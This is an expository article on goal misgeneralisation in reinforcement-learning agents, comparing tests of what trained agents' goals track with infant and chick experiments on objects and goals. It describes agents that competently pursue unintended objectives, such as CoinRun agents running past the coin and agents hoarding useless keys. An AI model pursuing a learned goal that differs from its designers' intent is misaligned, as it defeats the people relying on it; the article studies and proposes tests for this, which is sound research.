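# Do learned agents attach their goals to objects or to surface features?

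## Agents, rewards and what a learned goal can be about

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, such as +10 for touching a coin in a video game and 0 for everything else. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a high reward, but it often doesn't determine which property of the rewarded event guides that behaviour. An agent that has learned to reach a yellow coin at the right-hand end of a level may be seeking that coin, coins in general, anything yellow, or the right-hand end. As long as all four coincide, nobody can tell from the score which one it is seeking. They lead to different behaviour once the designer moves or repaints the coin. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and newborn animals,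 which cannot explain what they are reaching for, and some of the experiments that distinguish between possible goals come from psychology.

### The parts of an agent

At each step the agent receives an observation, which for many game-playing agents is the grid of pixels on the screen. Its policy turns the observation, sometimes together with a record of earlier ones, into an action. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards typically counting for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the agent gains slightly by reaching it sooner. Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come from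 the current situation, which the training algorithm uses to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The policy and the value estimate need not track the same object or feature.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how observations, or the agent's internal summary of them, will change, often given the agent's actions. Unlike a policy, which outputs an action, it outputs a prediction that an agent can use to test possible actions before taking one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that researchers use the term loosely, for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions.

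Robotics uses two more kinds of system. A vision-language model takes in images and text. Because it is trained on huge collections of both, it can recognise objects and interpret instructions without any robot data. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that developers make by training a vision-language model further, until it produces movements from camera images and an instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 system that wrote robot actions as text.

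Any of these systems may meet a distribution shift, a difference between the environments used in training and those that come later. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some robot policies with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after minor changes to the scene. Such a failure shows that the policy's behaviour depended on something in the old scene, but it doesn't show what that was.

### What a goal can follow

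The target of a goal is whatever the agent's goal-directed behaviour follows when an experimenter varies the possible targets independently. This requires first checking that the behaviour is goal-directed. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a standard test in which the experimenter moves the water in a rat's maze to a new spot. A rat that stops running to the old spot after minimal training gives evidence of a goal, whereas one that keeps running there may have only a habit. Artificial agents need a second test, because an agent that keeps returning to the old spot might have the spot itself as its goal. If the experimenter changes the starting square or the walls, an agent that seeks the spot finds a new route to it, while a memorised sequence of moves fails.

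A learned goal can be about a place or a direction. A direction has no end point, so an agent that has learned "go right" carries on past the square where the coin used to be. In the platform game CoinRun, agents that had always found the coin at the far right generally ignored it when it was elsewhere and ran on to the end.

A surface feature is a property visible in the current image, such as colour, shape or position on the screen, no matter what has it. An agent whose goal attaches to yellow will go to a yellow coin, a yellow gem or a yellow patch of wall.

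An object is a bounded thing that stays the same thing when it moves, changes its look or goes out of sight. A goal can be about a kind of object, such as coins, or a shape, such as discs. When a coin is turned edge-on, it appears in the image as a thin bar, so an agent that seeks coins should still go to it, but an agent that seeks discs should not. In a flat maze drawn from above, a coin always looks like a disc, so no test can tell the two agents apart.

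The goal may also attach to one particular coin. Suppose an experimenter swaps two identical coins while the agent watches. The image after the swap is identical to the image before it, so a policy whose only input is the current image has to act the same way in both cases and cannot follow the original coin. Many existing agents have this limit. The game-playing networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) have no memory, and Kadam and Parsa note that most vision-language-action models also act on the current time step alone. However they are trained, such systems cannot learn a goal directed at one object among look-alikes.

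Lastly, behaviour may follow something that merely accompanies the reward. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which only opening chests earns reward and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. A similar tendency can appear with no reward for keys at all. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a text maze, with instructions explaining what keys and doors do. In mazes with a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

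### One maze and three reward functions

Take a maze on a five-by-five grid. In every training episode a yellow line lies in the top-right square, and nothing else in the maze is yellow or line-shaped. The walls and the agent's starting square vary, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the line. The rewards can follow the scheme that Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used in their own mazes: +1 for the move that reaches the goal and −0.1 for every other move. Here are three reward functions, where s′ is the square on which a move ends:

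```
R_corner(s′) = +1 if s′ is the top-right square,    otherwise −0.1
R_yellow(s′) = +1 if s′ holds something yellow,     otherwise −0.1
R_line(s′)   = +1 if s′ holds a line,               otherwise −0.1
```

In each training maze, the top-right square is also the only square that holds something yellow and the only one that holds a line. The three reward functions therefore give the same reward for every possible move, and a policy's return is the same under all three, whether the policy is good or bad. An agent that reaches this square after n moves earns 1 − 0.1(n − 1), which is 0.7 for a route of four moves and 0.3 for a route of eight.

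Abel and Ho hold that the numbers in a reward function get their meaning only from the preferences over behaviour that they express. On that view, the three functions express the same goal inside the training mazes. The observations, actions and rewards are identical whichever function the designer had in mind, so further training in these mazes cannot favour one over another. The choice among them depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and learning algorithm to pick up some regularities more readily than others, and on chance, such as the network's random initial weights.

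An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the intended objective and another one don't agree perfectly in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows this for two objectives that have the same best policies in training. If the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well there, it may output one that pursues the unintended objective elsewhere. The proof doesn't estimate how often this happens. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that including a few training mazes that separate the goals may not be enough to prevent it. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and one maze in a thousand has the line somewhere other than the corner. An agent that always heads for the corner, and is otherwise perfect, loses at most 0.001 in average return. A training run that stops within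 0.001 of the best possible score can therefore end with that agent.

Now for a maze in which the three functions part. It has no inner walls, and the agent starts in the central square. The top-right corner is empty, a yellow gem lies in the top-left corner and a red line in the bottom-right one. Reaching any of these three corners ends the episode. Each is four moves away, so none wins by being nearest. An agent that takes the shortest route earns the following returns:

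| The agent goes to | R_corner | R_yellow | R_line |
|---|---|---|---|
| the empty corner | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| the yellow gem | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| the red line | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with a yellow line in random places, which ruled out the corner as its goal, and then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent's choice in such a test can only distinguish between goals that would lead it to different places. Going to the gem is evidence against the corner and against lines, but the agent could be following yellow as people see it or, for instance, high values in one of the image's colour channels.

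### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An agent can earn a low return in the test maze because it navigates badly or because it walks straight to the wrong thing. Earlier writers had already distinguished these failures, and Langosco and colleagues describe the distinction in terms of two objectives. The intended objective is the goal that the designer rewarded, and the behavioural objective is the goal that the trained agent's behaviour appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, after a distribution shift, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because its behavioural objective differs from the intended one. This can happen even when the reward function is flawless, so it differs from the fault of a badly written reward function, where the agent scores well but the designer dislikes the result.

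Whether an agent has misgeneralised depends on what the designer wanted. An agent that heads for the yellow gem has misgeneralised if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but has succeeded if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, even though its behaviour and the target of its goal are the same in both cases.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that fails in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it was accompanied by an expert partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, another thing that merely goes along with the reward. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently followed that partner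 and collected penalties.

In practice, experimenters measure competence and preference separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured competence by episode length. In their small mazes, a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and a randomly moving agent needed about 96. They measured preference by counting which of two objects the agent reached first. An agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

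Langosco and colleagues also tried to formalise the distinction. They compared two explanations of a path through a small grid: that it came from an agent seeking a particular square, or that it came from a "device", an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. One policy reliably walked to the place where the goal had been in training. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent, although it was missing the real goal. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random once the experimenters changed its starting square. Its probability of being an agent was 0.07. The method works on a toy grid, but they concede that it is hard to apply more widely because it requires a prior probability for every candidate goal and the computation soon becomes intractable.

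### What behaviour follows and what the network represents

None of these definitions refers to anything inside the network. The behavioural objective is a summary of what the agent does, whether or not there is some further fact about which goal it has. A network may well represent something that the agent's behaviour ignores.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. It had been trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Halfway through the network, they examined 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese's position, so the network had that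 information even though it often sent the agent to the corner.

The eleven channels also affected where the agent went. The researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze and looked at a fork where one way led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the second maze lay in a different place, against 11% when it lay in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network often sent the agent towards the matching spot in the maze, though it was harder to steer the agent to some spots.

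Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers need to look inside an agent because its behaviour can mislead. An agent that never reaches its goal may lack the ability, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well when that serves it. They trained probes, small models that try to predict a given fact from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the maze from their language model, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the policy uses it. Mini and colleagues came closer to showing use by editing a network's record of where something was and then checking where the agent went.

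## How infants and newborn chicks pick out objects and goals

Psychologists study infants by changing the scene in front of them and recording where they look or reach, since they cannot edit an infant's brain as Mini and colleagues edited their maze-solving network. These experiments can separate an object from its appearance and its location, and most of the designs need only small changes to work on an artificial agent. In the infant studies, though, the goal usually belongs to somebody else. The infant watches an actor reach for a toy, and the experimenter tests what the infant expects the actor to reach for next. Studies of newborn chicks test an animal's own goal, because a chick walks towards the object it has bonded with.

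### What makes something an object

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants start life with core knowledge, a few early systems for making sense of things such as objects, numbers and other people. The system for objects rests on four principles, none of which depends on what a thing looks like or what it is for:

- **Cohesion:** the parts of an object hold together as it moves, and two objects do not fuse into one.
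- **Continuity:** an object travels along an unbroken path, so it cannot vanish in one place and turn up in another without crossing the space between.
- **Solidity:** two objects cannot fill the same space at the same time, so one cannot pass through another.
- **Contact:** one lifeless object can set another moving only by touching it.

Much of the evidence comes from events that break a principle. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, such as a drawbridge that seems to swing through a hidden box. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, cite a similar finding that five-month-olds expect an object to start moving only when another moving object touches it, unless it seems able to move by itself.

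A single image often doesn't show whether something satisfies these principles. For example, a coin painted on a wall and a real coin resting against it may look the same until the real one moves. An agent whose goal is attached to objects in Spelke's sense therefore needs information, such as how things move, that an agent whose goal is attached to the color yellow doesn't need.

### One object or two

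An agent that seeks a particular object has to tell whether it has met one object twice or two different objects. Psychologists call this individuation. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, distinguish it from identification, which also ties features to each object. An infant who has only individuated two toys behind a screen represents two objects there, while one who has also identified them represents, say, a yellow ball and a pink bear.

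In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey reported an experiment in which infants could tell that there were two toys only from how they looked. A rubber duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a toy truck came out from the other side and went back. The infants never saw both at once, so the movements alone could have come from one object that moved back and forth behind the screen and changed its appearance. When the screen dropped to reveal a single toy, twelve-month-olds looked longer, as though they had expected two, but ten-month-olds did not.

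Spaepen and Spelke (2007) note in *Will any doll do?* that the younger infants were sensitive to the difference between the toys, and that they did expect two toys once the toys' positions and movements made the number clear. An experimenter can make the number clear by showing both toys at once, one on each side of the screen. Infants can also use objects' paths to tell how many there are, even when the objects look identical. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, describe a version with two screens and a gap between them. A yellow duck appears from behind one screen and goes back, and then an identical duck does the same at the other. A single duck would have had to cross the gap, and infants show surprise when the screens lift to reveal only one duck.

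Some differences in appearance still do not lead twelve-month-olds to expect two objects. Spaepen and Spelke describe a later study by Xu, Carey and Quint in which infants of this age saw a china coffee mug and a plastic sippy cup. The infants noticed the difference but expected two objects only when the objects differed in kind. The age at which infants succeed also varies with the toys. In another study, ten-month-olds could separate a doll's head from an object that did not look human, but could not separate two dolls' heads.

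Adults, too, can give more weight to an object's path than to its appearance when judging whether it is the same object. Decock (2018), in *Cognitive Metaphysics*, reviews experiments in which an object goes into a tunnel and something that looks different comes out. People tend to see one object that has changed if it comes out on time, and two objects if it comes out late. Rhesus monkeys that watched a lemon go in and a kiwi come out likewise suspected a second piece of fruit only when there was a delay. A goal attached to a persistent object in this sense would carry over from the lemon to the kiwi, but a goal attached to yellow would not.

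### Reaching for a toy or reaching to a place

In 1998 Amanda Woodward reported an experiment on what infants see as the goal of another person's reach. Two toys sat on a stage, and an actor repeatedly reached for the same toy in the same place. This continued until the infant habituated, meaning that its looking time dropped to a set level. The toys then changed places out of the infant's sight. In the test, the actor sometimes reached to the old place for the other toy and sometimes to the new place for the original toy.

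Infants of six and nine months looked longer at the reach for the new toy than at the reach to the new place, and five-month-olds showed a weaker form of the same pattern. If they had learned only where the hand went, the reach to the new place should have surprised them more. Two comparisons suggest that infants were responding to an action, and not merely to the toy that was touched. Robson and Kuhlmeier report that when a rigid stick replaced the hand, infants looked longer at the new path than at the new toy. In a follow-up, nine-month-olds who had seen the back of a hand come down on a toy did not respond to a change of toy as nine-month-olds did after a grasp.

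Woodward's habituation phase leaves the goal ambiguous because the actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place by the same route. The imaginary five-by-five maze with three reward functions had the same problem, since the yellow line was always in the top-right square. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people’s reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke showed this kind of ambiguous event to three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, and then changed which part of the event stayed constant. Each experiment involved 20 or 24 infants. The toys changed colour and a bell sounded whenever the actor touched one, because earlier work had found that such effects help infants of this age see a reach as purposeful.

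| What the actor did during habituation | Looking time when the hand later went to a different object | Looking time when it went to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reached for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reached for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reached to one place for two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Reached to one place for two objects, then moved to a new seat for the test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
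| Let a hand fall on one object in two places while looking away | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

Infants in the first experiment watched in a laboratory and the others watched at home by video call, so only the two times within a row are comparable. When the evidence was ambiguous, three-month-olds did not favour either the object or the place as the goal. They expected further reaches for an object if earlier reaches had followed it to different places, and further reaches to a place if earlier reaches had gone there whatever object it held. The change of seat gave every test reach a new path, so the infants in that experiment had not simply learned a movement. Infants formed no expectation from the falling hand, so they were probably not just tracking where the colour change happened.

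Woo and colleagues conclude that three-month-olds treat reaching as purposeful but don't assume what the purpose is. Older infants take the object to be the goal in Woodward's ambiguous case, presumably because they have learned that people usually reach for things. In a trained network, inductive bias resolves this kind of ambiguity.

### This truck or any truck

Spaepen and Spelke report six experiments on how specifically twelve-month-olds interpret the goal of a person's reach. They begin by contrasting someone at the bathroom sink, who reaches for a particular toothbrush, with someone in a shop, who would accept any toothbrush of the right kind. The experiments used two trucks, a red one for towing and an orange one for dumping, and two dolls that differed in race and gender.

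The first experiment repeated Woodward's with a truck and a doll. After the toys changed places, the 16 infants looked longer when the actor reached for the toy she had ignored. In the second experiment, with another 16 infants, the experimenters also replaced each toy with another of the same kind while a screen hid the stage. An infant who thought that the actor wanted one particular truck would have had no idea which toy she would reach for next. The infants still looked longer when she switched from trucks to dolls or from dolls to trucks, and the effect was about as strong as before.

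The infants might have failed to tell the two trucks apart. In the third experiment, 12 infants looked at two copies of one toy and then saw that toy beside the other toy of the same type. They looked more at the new toy, whether the toys were trucks or dolls.

The fourth experiment made a narrow goal much easier to see. Each of 20 infants watched the actor choose between two trucks or between two dolls, and she took the same one every time. An adult would probably conclude that she wanted that particular toy. After the toys had swapped places, the infants looked for about the same length of time whichever toy she reached for.

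Because the screen had hidden the exchange, the infants might have lost track of which toy was which. In the last two experiments, one with dolls and one with trucks, the toys stayed in view and slid slowly to their new places with no visible cause. The 16 infants in each experiment could follow the original toy all the way, but they still showed no reliable difference between the two reaches.

Spaepen and Spelke conclude that infants take a reach as directed at a category at least as broad as "truck" or "doll". This surprised them, because young infants are otherwise best at following an object's path. The category could be much broader than "truck", since a truck differs from a doll in being a vehicle, an artefact and a lifeless thing. Spaepen and Spelke also allow that infants may have relied not on a category but on coarse features that distinguish trucks from dolls, such as a face or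 a rigid, angular body. Their experiments are evidence against infants tying the goal to an individual object, but they don't show whether infants tie it to a kind of object or to a rough shape.

The six experiments are also weaker evidence against an individual goal than their number suggests. Three of them rely on null results from groups of 16 to 20 infants, and during habituation the actor always reached to one place. Spaepen and Spelke suggest that infants might succeed if the toys visibly moved between all the habituation trials and the actor kept following the same one. Later work by Woo and colleagues gives this some support, because three-month-olds took an object to be the actor's goal only after they had seen the actor follow it to a second place.

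Infants may also fail to act on an expectation that shows up in their looking. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, found that 14-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached for a new toy. The actor later asked for help when both toys were out of her reach and sight. The 14-month-olds handed her a toy but, unlike 24-month-olds, did not use her earlier choice to decide which one.

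### A child's own toy

Older children care which individual object they get when one of them is their own. Decock describes a study by Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom in which children between three and six brought a favourite toy to the laboratory. The experimenters showed them a "duplication machine" that appeared to copy a green wooden log or a rubber animal, and then put the child's own toy in it. Many children chose the toy they thought was the original. Some were too afraid to let their toy go into the machine.

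As far as these children knew, the copy had the same colour, shape and kind as the original. Their preference must therefore have depended on which toy had been theirs all along, which no image of the two toys could show. Decock takes the study as evidence that people's idea of an object involves more than a bundle of properties. The study doesn't show that Spaepen and Spelke were wrong about infants. The children were years older, and they were choosing for themselves among things they loved, while the infants were watching a stranger reach for a truck. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

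### What a chick walks towards

Domestic chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after they hatch. A chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets and follows it, a process called filial imprinting. In nature this object is usually the mother hen, but it can also be a red ball or an animated shape on a monitor. Experimenters can therefore choose which object a chick will seek and control what it has seen before the test. The direction the chick walks is then direct evidence of what it is seeking.

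*Thinking chickens* (Marino, 2017) describes a test in which chicks that had imprinted on a red triangle could approach either a partly covered triangle or one with a piece missing. Both showed an incomplete red shape. The chicks went to the covered one, so they seem to have treated it as a whole triangle, as people do.

Chicks also look for objects that are completely hidden. Versace and Vallortigara describe an experiment by Chiandetti and Vallortigara in which chicks that had never seen one thing hide another expected to find the object they had imprinted on behind a screen large enough to hide it, rather than behind a smaller one. Chicks do less well when they have to infer where a ball has stopped from the direction it was moving before it disappeared. Marino, who argues that people underrate chickens, still concludes that young chicks' success with fully hidden objects seems limited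 to situations that resemble natural social ones. Researchers have since built tasks similar to Chiandetti and Vallortigara's for artificial agents.

Chicks in such experiments may be seeking any companions with a certain look rather than one particular companion. Versace and Vallortigara describe chicks that watched four imprinting objects go behind one screen and one go behind another. Some of the objects then moved from one screen to the other, and the chicks chose the screen that now hid more of them. A chick attached to one particular object would have no reason to prefer the larger group unless that object was in it.

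Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, studied what a chick has to see to recognise its object. By surface features they mean the colour, texture and shading inside an object's outline. They don't include the outline itself, though it can also be read from an image. They raised each chick alone in a chamber with monitors on two facing walls, and fed it grain because a heap of grain doesn't hold together like an object.

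In the first experiment, chicks spent a week with one virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Eleven chicks saw an object with shaded surfaces, and 12 saw a line drawing. In the second week, each chick had 168 trials with its own object on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. The unfamiliar object appeared from the angle the chick knew, while the chick's own object usually appeared from a new angle. On those new-angle trials, the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before. All 11 chicks with shaded objects still preferred their own. The chicks with line drawings performed at chance as a group, and the four that did better than chance still did much worse than the chicks with shaded objects.

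A second experiment showed the object from all sides during the first week and had a similar result. All ten chicks with shaded objects recognised theirs from a new angle, compared with one of ten with line drawings. But the chicks had imprinted less strongly on the drawings, which also differed from the shaded objects in colour and contrast. Wood and Wood therefore ran a third experiment with flat red shapes, either filled in or only outlined, and this time the two groups imprinted about equally strongly. Eight of 12 chicks with filled shapes preferred the familiar shapes to new ones, compared with one of ten with outlines. A chick that shows no preference may still see a difference, as Wood and Wood acknowledge, and chicks might have been able to learn from a richer world of line drawings.

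These chicks needed colour and shading to learn what their object was, but in the first two experiments their goal was not tied to any one view of it. A network might likewise need surface features in training and end up with a goal that stays attached to the object when those features change. However, the chicks' goal may not have been tied to one particular object. During the first week of the first experiment, the object switched walls every two hours, after a minute of darkness, so the chick could not follow it along a continuous path. Another object that looked the same as the first from every side would presumably have served as well.

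### Features without objects

Hildebrandt and colleagues doubt that infants represent objects at all. They argue mainly against a two-system model by Stavans and colleagues. In this model, an object-file system keeps a record for each thing and updates it as the thing moves. A physical-reasoning system predicts what will happen in an event, such as one thing passing behind another, using the features that matter in that type of event. When the two systems give different counts of the things behind a screen, the infant may end up with no expectation.

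Hildebrandt and colleagues review six types of individuation experiment and find that the physical-reasoning system alone accounts for what infants expect in five. In the sixth, two different balls appear one after the other. The object-file system registers one ball and the physical-reasoning system registers two, but infants seem to expect neither number. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that infants are not yet familiar with this sort of change and so cannot predict what comes next. On their view, object files are not needed to explain the results, and infants learn which patterns of features tend to follow which.

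Hildebrandt and colleagues interpret the experiment with two ducks and two screens in the same way. Two screens produce a different pattern of edges from one screen, and an infant could use that difference to predict what will appear when the screens lift. A video camera records enough to tell the scenes apart without counting anything, and some neural networks predict the next frames of a video without keeping a separate record of each object. Hildebrandt and colleagues cite these systems only to show that this can be done without individuating objects, and they accept that human adults do individuate them.

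The count of five out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds. In three of the five, the object-file system makes the same correct prediction, so only two favour physical reasoning alone. The feature account also needs a further assumption, about what infants find familiar, to predict the failure with the two balls. It defines features very broadly, to include patterns that unfold over time, so even a duck's movement counts as a change of features within a larger pattern. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that any difference in number an infant can perceive will involve some difference of that sort, which makes the account hard to refute with the usual experiments. An agent that tracked such patterns well enough might follow a particular coin through a swap, and it would then behave like an agent whose goal attaches to an object.

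They propose a test that could count against their view. A child plays with several identical toy fire engines, only one of which has a working siren. The child then chooses whether to put the toys in a box with compartments or one without, and someone will shake the box. A child who understands that the engines could get mixed up should prefer the compartments. Hood and Bloom's study comes close, since the original toy and its copy supposedly differed only in their history, but it involved children well past infancy.

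Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that infants often represent a hidden object without its features. In work that Robson and Kuhlmeier review, infants who had seen two Elmo dolls go out of sight one after the other expected to find two dolls, but accepted two Ernie dolls in their place. Infants first notice that one of two hidden objects has changed identity at about six months, and only if each object is behind its own screen.

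This complicates studies in Woodward's style, because the toys usually change places out of sight. An infant who looks equally at both reaches may have understood the goal but forgotten what the toy looked like. The last two experiments by Spaepen and Spelke partly address this concern, because the toys stayed in view and the infants still showed no sign of following an individual toy. Five-month-olds also succeeded in Woodward's original experiment, which shows that they can remember enough of a toy's features to tell it from a very different one. Their task was easier than Xu and Carey's in one respect. Both toys were visible in the test, so the infants only had to recognise one, not infer how many there were.

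### A swap test for any agent

Woodward's design can be used with an artificial agent if the experimenter records the agent's choice instead of an observer's surprise. Suppose a designer trains an agent to go to a red toy truck on the left shelf. A blue doll stands on the right shelf, and the agent always starts between the shelves. Its goal could be about the left shelf, the leftward direction, red things, things with the outline of a truck seen from the side, trucks in general, or this truck.

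The basic swap test exchanges the truck and the doll. An agent that goes to the doll is following the place or the direction, and one that goes to the truck is following something about the truck. Four more tests narrow the answer down, each starting again from the training arrangement:

- **New start:** the agent begins to the left of both shelves.
- **Colour exchange:** the truck becomes blue and the doll becomes red.
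- **Cut-out:** the truck turns to face the agent end-on, and a flat blue board with the side outline of a truck replaces the doll.
- **Look-alikes:** an identical truck replaces the doll, and the two trucks change places while the agent watches.

| Target of the goal | Truck and doll swap | New start | Colour exchange | Cut-out | Look-alikes swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand shelf | doll | truck | truck | truck | copy |
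| Leftward direction | doll | neither | truck | truck | copy |
| Red | truck | truck | doll | truck | either |
| Side outline of a truck | truck | truck | truck | board | either |
| Trucks in general | truck | truck | truck | truck | either |
| This truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | original |

Each row is different, so the five tests together can separate the six targets. The basic swap alone cannot, because the agent should go to the truck under four of the six. To find out how broad a kind is, the experimenter can use the substitution from Spaepen and Spelke's second experiment, replacing the red truck with a different truck, and then with a bus or a boat.

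Spaepen and Spelke's infants preferred looking at dolls in some of the experiments, and the design controlled for this by making the doll the goal for half of them and the truck for the other half. An agent may likewise favor red for reasons unrelated to this reward, so the experimenter should also train some agents to seek the doll, and others with the shelves reversed. The agent should not learn during the tests, or its later choices will partly reflect the earlier tests. If an agent fails to reach anything, the experimenter learns about its competence but nothing about its target.

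Real agents may also give mixed results, like the one that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The experimenter then has to report how often the agent made each choice, and may have to conclude that more than one property guides it. "Either" in the last column is also ambiguous. An agent that goes to the two trucks equally often may want any truck, or it may want the original and have lost track of it, as Spaepen and Spelke feared of their infants. An agent without memory cannot pass this test, whatever its goal. If the agent has memory, the experimenter can first check that it can follow a truck through a swap by rewarding it for pointing out which truck had been on the left.

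## Goals attached to a place or a direction

In the basic swap test, an agent that goes to the doll is following a place or a direction. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such goals experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. They took two games from Procgen, a suite that generates a new level for each episode, kept the reward in one place during training, and moved it in the test levels.

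### Past the coin and past the cheese

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and earns its only reward, 10 points, by touching a coin. Hitting an enemy or obstacle ends the episode. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with widely varied obstacles, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

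Such an agent still touches the coin by accident now and then. One baseline for this is how often it would have touched an invisible coin. The trained agent touched the visible coin more often than this baseline predicts, so it may be slightly attracted to the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline, a script that moves right and jumps at random. In 50,000 test levels, their trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, and the script got it 55.50% of the time. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the gap. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

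In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze seen from above. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the agent went past it to the corner.

### A direction in the policy, a wall in the value estimate

When the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, it could be heading right or heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, so the policy was following a direction.

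Across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view, the agent's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the episodes with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent then ran on into positions with a lower estimate.

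The policy and the value estimate ended up with different targets, even though they came from the same network and shared most of its visual processing. This was possible because no agent could pass the wall in training, so running right never took an agent beyond the place with the highest estimate. Langosco and colleagues warn that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if the value estimate were correct.

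### Why a place can win

Machine-learning researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts success in training but stops predicting it when the environment changes. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents pick up a shortcut more easily when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

Moving right has both advantages in CoinRun. The coin takes up few pixels and is off screen for most of an episode, because the screen shows only the part of the level around the agent. The agent can move right from the first step, and if it does, it is already heading for the coin when the coin comes into view, so recognising the coin would add almost nothing to its score. Brown and Young saw a related effect in agents trained on two goals in turn, where a feature that already attracted an agent hindered it from learning a new one.

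The network may then never learn to represent the coin in a usable form. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it seemed uncertain. The agent mostly did so at the end wall, after it had missed the coin. They then trained two programs, on levels with moved coins, to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen as input and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer and called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, typically near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect and concerns one late layer, so an earlier layer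 might still represent the coin.

In the maze, the agent sees the cheese from the start, but it doesn't need to find the cheese in the image if the cheese is always in the corner during training. Going to a fixed place no longer works reliably when the reward moves around in training, as it did in the maze with the yellow gem. Robot arms that return to an object's old place may have learned a similar shortcut.

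### How much variety it takes

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the place and the object call for different behaviour. Several groups have measured how much of this variety an agent needs:

| Game | Shortcut | Variety that largely corrected the goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | going right | coin placed at random in 2% of levels | Langosco and colleagues |
| CoinRun | going right | coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level | *Goal Misgeneralization* |
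| Maze with cheese in a corner | the corner | cheese elsewhere in about 10% of levels | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Maze with cheese on a dish | the dish | cheese and dish apart in about 1% of levels | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and chests | collecting keys | more keys than chests in about 10% of levels | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

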